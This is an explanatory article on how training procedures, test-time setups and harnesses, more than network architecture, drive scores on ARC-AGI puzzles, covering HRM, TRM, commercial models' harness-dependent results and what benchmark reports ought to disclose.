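A puzzle score reflects the setup more than the architecture when replacing the network barely changes the score but changing the training or test procedure changes it substantially. This was true of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small looped model that became famous in 2025 for its scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The setup can also affect the scores of large commercial models. One scored 100% or 70% on the same puzzles, depending on what information it could retain between moves.

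### Puzzles that need little knowledge

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to color every enclosed area yellow. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but is much harder. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

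Architecture papers often use the ARC-AGI grids alongside hard Sudoku and large mazes. These puzzles require little knowledge, so a network with a few million parameters can learn them from about a thousand examples. A small research group can therefore afford to train several designs from scratch.

The puzzles also seem to need many dependent steps. Filling in one Sudoku square can determine the next, and hard Sudokus may require trying a digit and then erasing it. A maze solver that advances one square per round needs 60 rounds to cover a 60-square route, although a network could in principle do it in fewer by joining short stretches into longer ones, as in pointer doubling. Nobody has established how many steps an ARC-AGI puzzle takes, so we can't use a score on it to measure how long a chain a model can follow.

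### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient, an AI lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters and two recurrent modules, a slow "planner" and a fast "worker", which take turns updating the same internal state. After a short series of updates, the model produces a predicted grid and a score for whether to stop. If it continues, an outer loop feeds the prediction back in for another series of updates.

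Sapient reported that HRM solved 41% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, then tried HRM on hidden puzzles, where it solved 32% of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% of ARC-AGI-2, according to *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The foundation called 32% impressive for such a small model. It would have expected about 10% or less if HRM had merely overfitted to the public puzzles.

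Sapient trained HRM on 960 puzzles, including the 400 evaluation puzzles. For those 400, the training data contained the worked examples but not the grids HRM would have to solve. During the test, HRM received a new grid and the puzzle's ID, without the worked examples, so it had to have already stored the rule in its parameters. It can't attempt a puzzle whose ID was missing from its training.

Sapient also used augmentation, making extra copies of each puzzle by rotating it, flipping it or swapping its colors. HRM trained on up to 1,000 versions of each puzzle. In the test, it produced an answer for each version, undid the changes, and took a majority vote.

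### Which part mattered

ARC Prize changed one part of this system at a time:

| Change | Result on the public puzzles |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size instead of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two outer loops instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight outer loops instead of one | Score doubled |
| Training only on the 400 evaluation puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |
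| 300 versions of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |
| 30 versions instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

HRM's hierarchical design contributed little. An ordinary transformer did as well as HRM when both used one outer loop and nearly as well when both used many, even though nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. The two networks had the same number of parameters, but HRM did more computation, so even the small remaining gap may not be due to its design.

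The outer loop mattered much more, though mostly during training. A model trained with up to 16 loops but allowed only one in the test scored over 15 points higher than a model that had one loop in both. Running more loops in the test added less. If HRM's success had depended on working through a long chain of steps for each puzzle, cutting the loops in the test should have lowered its score more. Repeated refinement during training may have taught the network to make better first guesses.

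The other large contribution to HRM's score came from training on the evaluation puzzles' own examples. HRM kept about three-quarters of its score when the other 560 puzzles were removed from training. ARC Prize concluded that HRM does test-time training, which means adjusting a model's parameters to fit the puzzles it is about to solve. CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and colleagues, takes this further by training a new network on each puzzle alone. It solves about 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize.

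These results count against the hierarchy but not against looping, since the outer loop makes HRM a kind of looped transformer.

### Smaller and simpler models

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaced HRM's two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters, which repeatedly updates an internal state and a draft answer. ARC Prize reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its four-point lead over HRM on 400 puzzles could be due to chance. But TRM did at least as well with one network and a quarter of the parameters, which is further evidence that HRM didn't need its hierarchy.

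TRM's score doesn't establish that its architecture is responsible for its performance. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original results left it unclear how much came from the architecture, from extra computation during the test, or from what the model had learned about these particular tasks.

One way to find out is to change the network and keep the rest. Wang (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Model to ‘Think’?*, describes an experiment that replaced TRM's transformer layers with a mixture of Mamba-2, a state-space model, and attention. Both versions had about 6.8 million parameters and the same number of loops. Each produced hundreds of candidate answers per puzzle and ranked them by votes. The table shows how often the right answer was among the top candidates, in percent:

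| Candidates counted | Transformer | Mamba-2 hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.75 | 40.50 |
| 2 (the official rule) | 43.88 | 45.88 |
| 5 | 49.25 | 51.88 |
| 100 | 60.50 | 65.25 |
| 1,000 | 65.50 | 69.75 |

The two networks are never more than five points apart, but counting 1,000 candidates instead of one adds almost 25 points to the transformer's score. The hybrid's lead may also be partly luck. With five candidates, the hybrid solved 31 puzzles that the transformer missed and missed 23 that the transformer solved. The difference is only 1.1 standard errors by the formula for paired tests.

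Wang suggests that the hybrid explores more, since it produced 27% more distinct answers per puzzle. That helps only when many answers count, so researchers could make either network look better by choosing the number of candidate answers.

The choice of puzzle also matters. On mazes, the hybrid solved 80.6% and the transformer 60.8%, though unstable training makes this result preliminary. On Sudoku, both lost to a third design that mixed information from all the squares at once, without attention or Mamba layers. That approach may suit a small grid where every puzzle has the same layout.

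A model may not need an explicit loop. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and it matched HRM and TRM on the public puzzles. Like HRM, it uses a learned label for each puzzle and was trained on the evaluation puzzles' examples. The comparison isn't controlled, because other parts of the system also differ. The transformer also writes its grid one token at a time, so it can build on squares it has already filled in, much as a looped model builds on its last draft.

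ARC-AGI-2 scores at TRM's level don't require a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a program that searches for short rules that explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

### Is it fair to train on the same kind of puzzle?

Papers on small recursive models often compare them with commercial language models. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) makes this comparison for Attractor Models, in which one network proposes an answer and another refines it until further passes hardly change it. An Attractor Model with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples, solved 91.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus and 93.1% of a set of hard mazes. The paper reports 0% for DeepSeek R1, Claude and o3-mini.

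The small model's higher score may reflect its training on this kind of puzzle rather than its architecture. As far as anyone knows, the general models had not had the same training. If a person who had practiced Sudoku for a year beat someone who had just read the rules, we wouldn't conclude that they had a better brain.

But general models have sometimes been trained on puzzles from the benchmark too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI later said that 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset had been in the model's training data.

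Training on the test's own kind of puzzle is still a fair way to study an architecture, provided the rival designs get the same training. For this purpose, the relevant comparison in *Solve the Loop* is with standard transformers, which also scored 0% in the small-data tests, rather than with Claude. Even that comparison may exaggerate the new design's advantage. An ordinary transformer did nearly as well as HRM once it had the same outer loop and training procedure, and a convincing Sudoku experiment would give the transformer both.

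It is unclear how far such results carry over to larger models. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report that earlier recursive models collapse on these puzzles when made larger, whereas their own models improve. They also found that training moves the model's first proposal so close to the refined answer that the model can skip refinement after training with little loss. This resembles HRM, whose loops were most useful during training.

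### The same model at 100% and 70%

Tests of commercial models usually vary the setup while the network stays the same. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 70.3% in another.

An ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. A model scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the median person who finished that level. The model can reason for any length of time before each action, so the score doesn't measure how many reasoning steps it needed.

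ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, explains the two setups, or harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features. For GPT-6 Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

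In July, OpenAI argued for letting models keep their reasoning and condense their history. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could do both. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

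GPT-6 Astra's scores on the hidden games depended on the setup even more. The reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
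| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Reasoning effort would seem to matter enormously to someone who used only the Standard harness, and hardly at all to someone who used only the adapter. Higher spending can't explain the adapter's advantage, because its runs cost less at every effort level. Preserved reasoning may not explain all of it either. With effort set to "none" there should be little reasoning to preserve, unless that setting leaves some switched on, so condensing the history probably explains much of the advantage.

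Even the ranking of models can change:

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Claude's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and is presumably an adapter score, since Faisal gives 81.2% for the Standard harness. Whether Astra or Claude is ahead depends on the column.

Neither column isolates the effect of architecture, because these models also differ in size and training. Some outsiders suspect that the Astra models use looping. But the same network scores 100% with one memory and 70.3% with another, so the 100% score is not evidence of what looping contributes.

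Comparing scores across setups is even worse. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including the site's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, scored with the adapter, to Sol's 7.8%, scored with the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra's lead was 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large.

### Setups that do part of the work

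A custom setup can raise scores much further than a memory setting can. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official setup and 95.35% with this one, without any change to its parameters.

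Part of that gain may come from how they chose which runs to count. They reran every game that scored below 80, with Sol at a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on a game, so its average is 80. If it gets a second try whenever it scores 60, and the better score counts, its average rises to 90 even though the model hasn't improved.

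Custom setups can also fail on new games. With a hand-built setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the setup's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The first score probably reflects the designers' skill more than the model's.

The same difficulty applies to ARC Prize's 2026 competition, whose results came out on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams passed 85%. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Entries had to run offline, so they couldn't call a commercial model, but teams could otherwise combine any methods.

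*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such combination, which scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Several agents, all running a compressed open language model with 176 billion parameters, wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent revised their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component. The improvement since 2025 is real, but nobody can attribute it to a network design without testing what each component of such systems contributes, as ARC Prize did with HRM.

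### What a report needs to disclose

Chollet told The Decoder, in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that companies can use different settings as long as they clearly report the settings and the cost. To compare architectures, other researchers also need to be able to put a different network through the same procedure. For that, a report has to state:

- What the model trained on, and whether this included worked examples from the test puzzles.
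- How many altered versions of each puzzle the model saw in training and how many it solved in the test. These need separate numbers because, in HRM, the training versions mattered more.
- How many answers it could submit per puzzle, and whether the researchers reran any items and kept the better result.
- How many predictions went into a vote, and what the model scores with a single prediction.
- Whether any parameters changed during the test. Frieder did no training on the ARC-AGI-3 test games, for example, but one entry switched to a different set of trained parameters after six hours.
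- Which tools the model could use, and what it could remember between moves. ARC Prize leaves code execution and web search off by default and declares any exceptions.
- How many complete runs the score is based on. ARC Prize uses a single run, so the differences of a point or two among GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores mean little.
- What the test actually cost, and whether this includes training. HRM's $1.48 per puzzle does, because it trained and solved the puzzles in the same run. A budget limit is no substitute for this figure. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but every GPT-6 Astra run in the table above cost more than $17,000.
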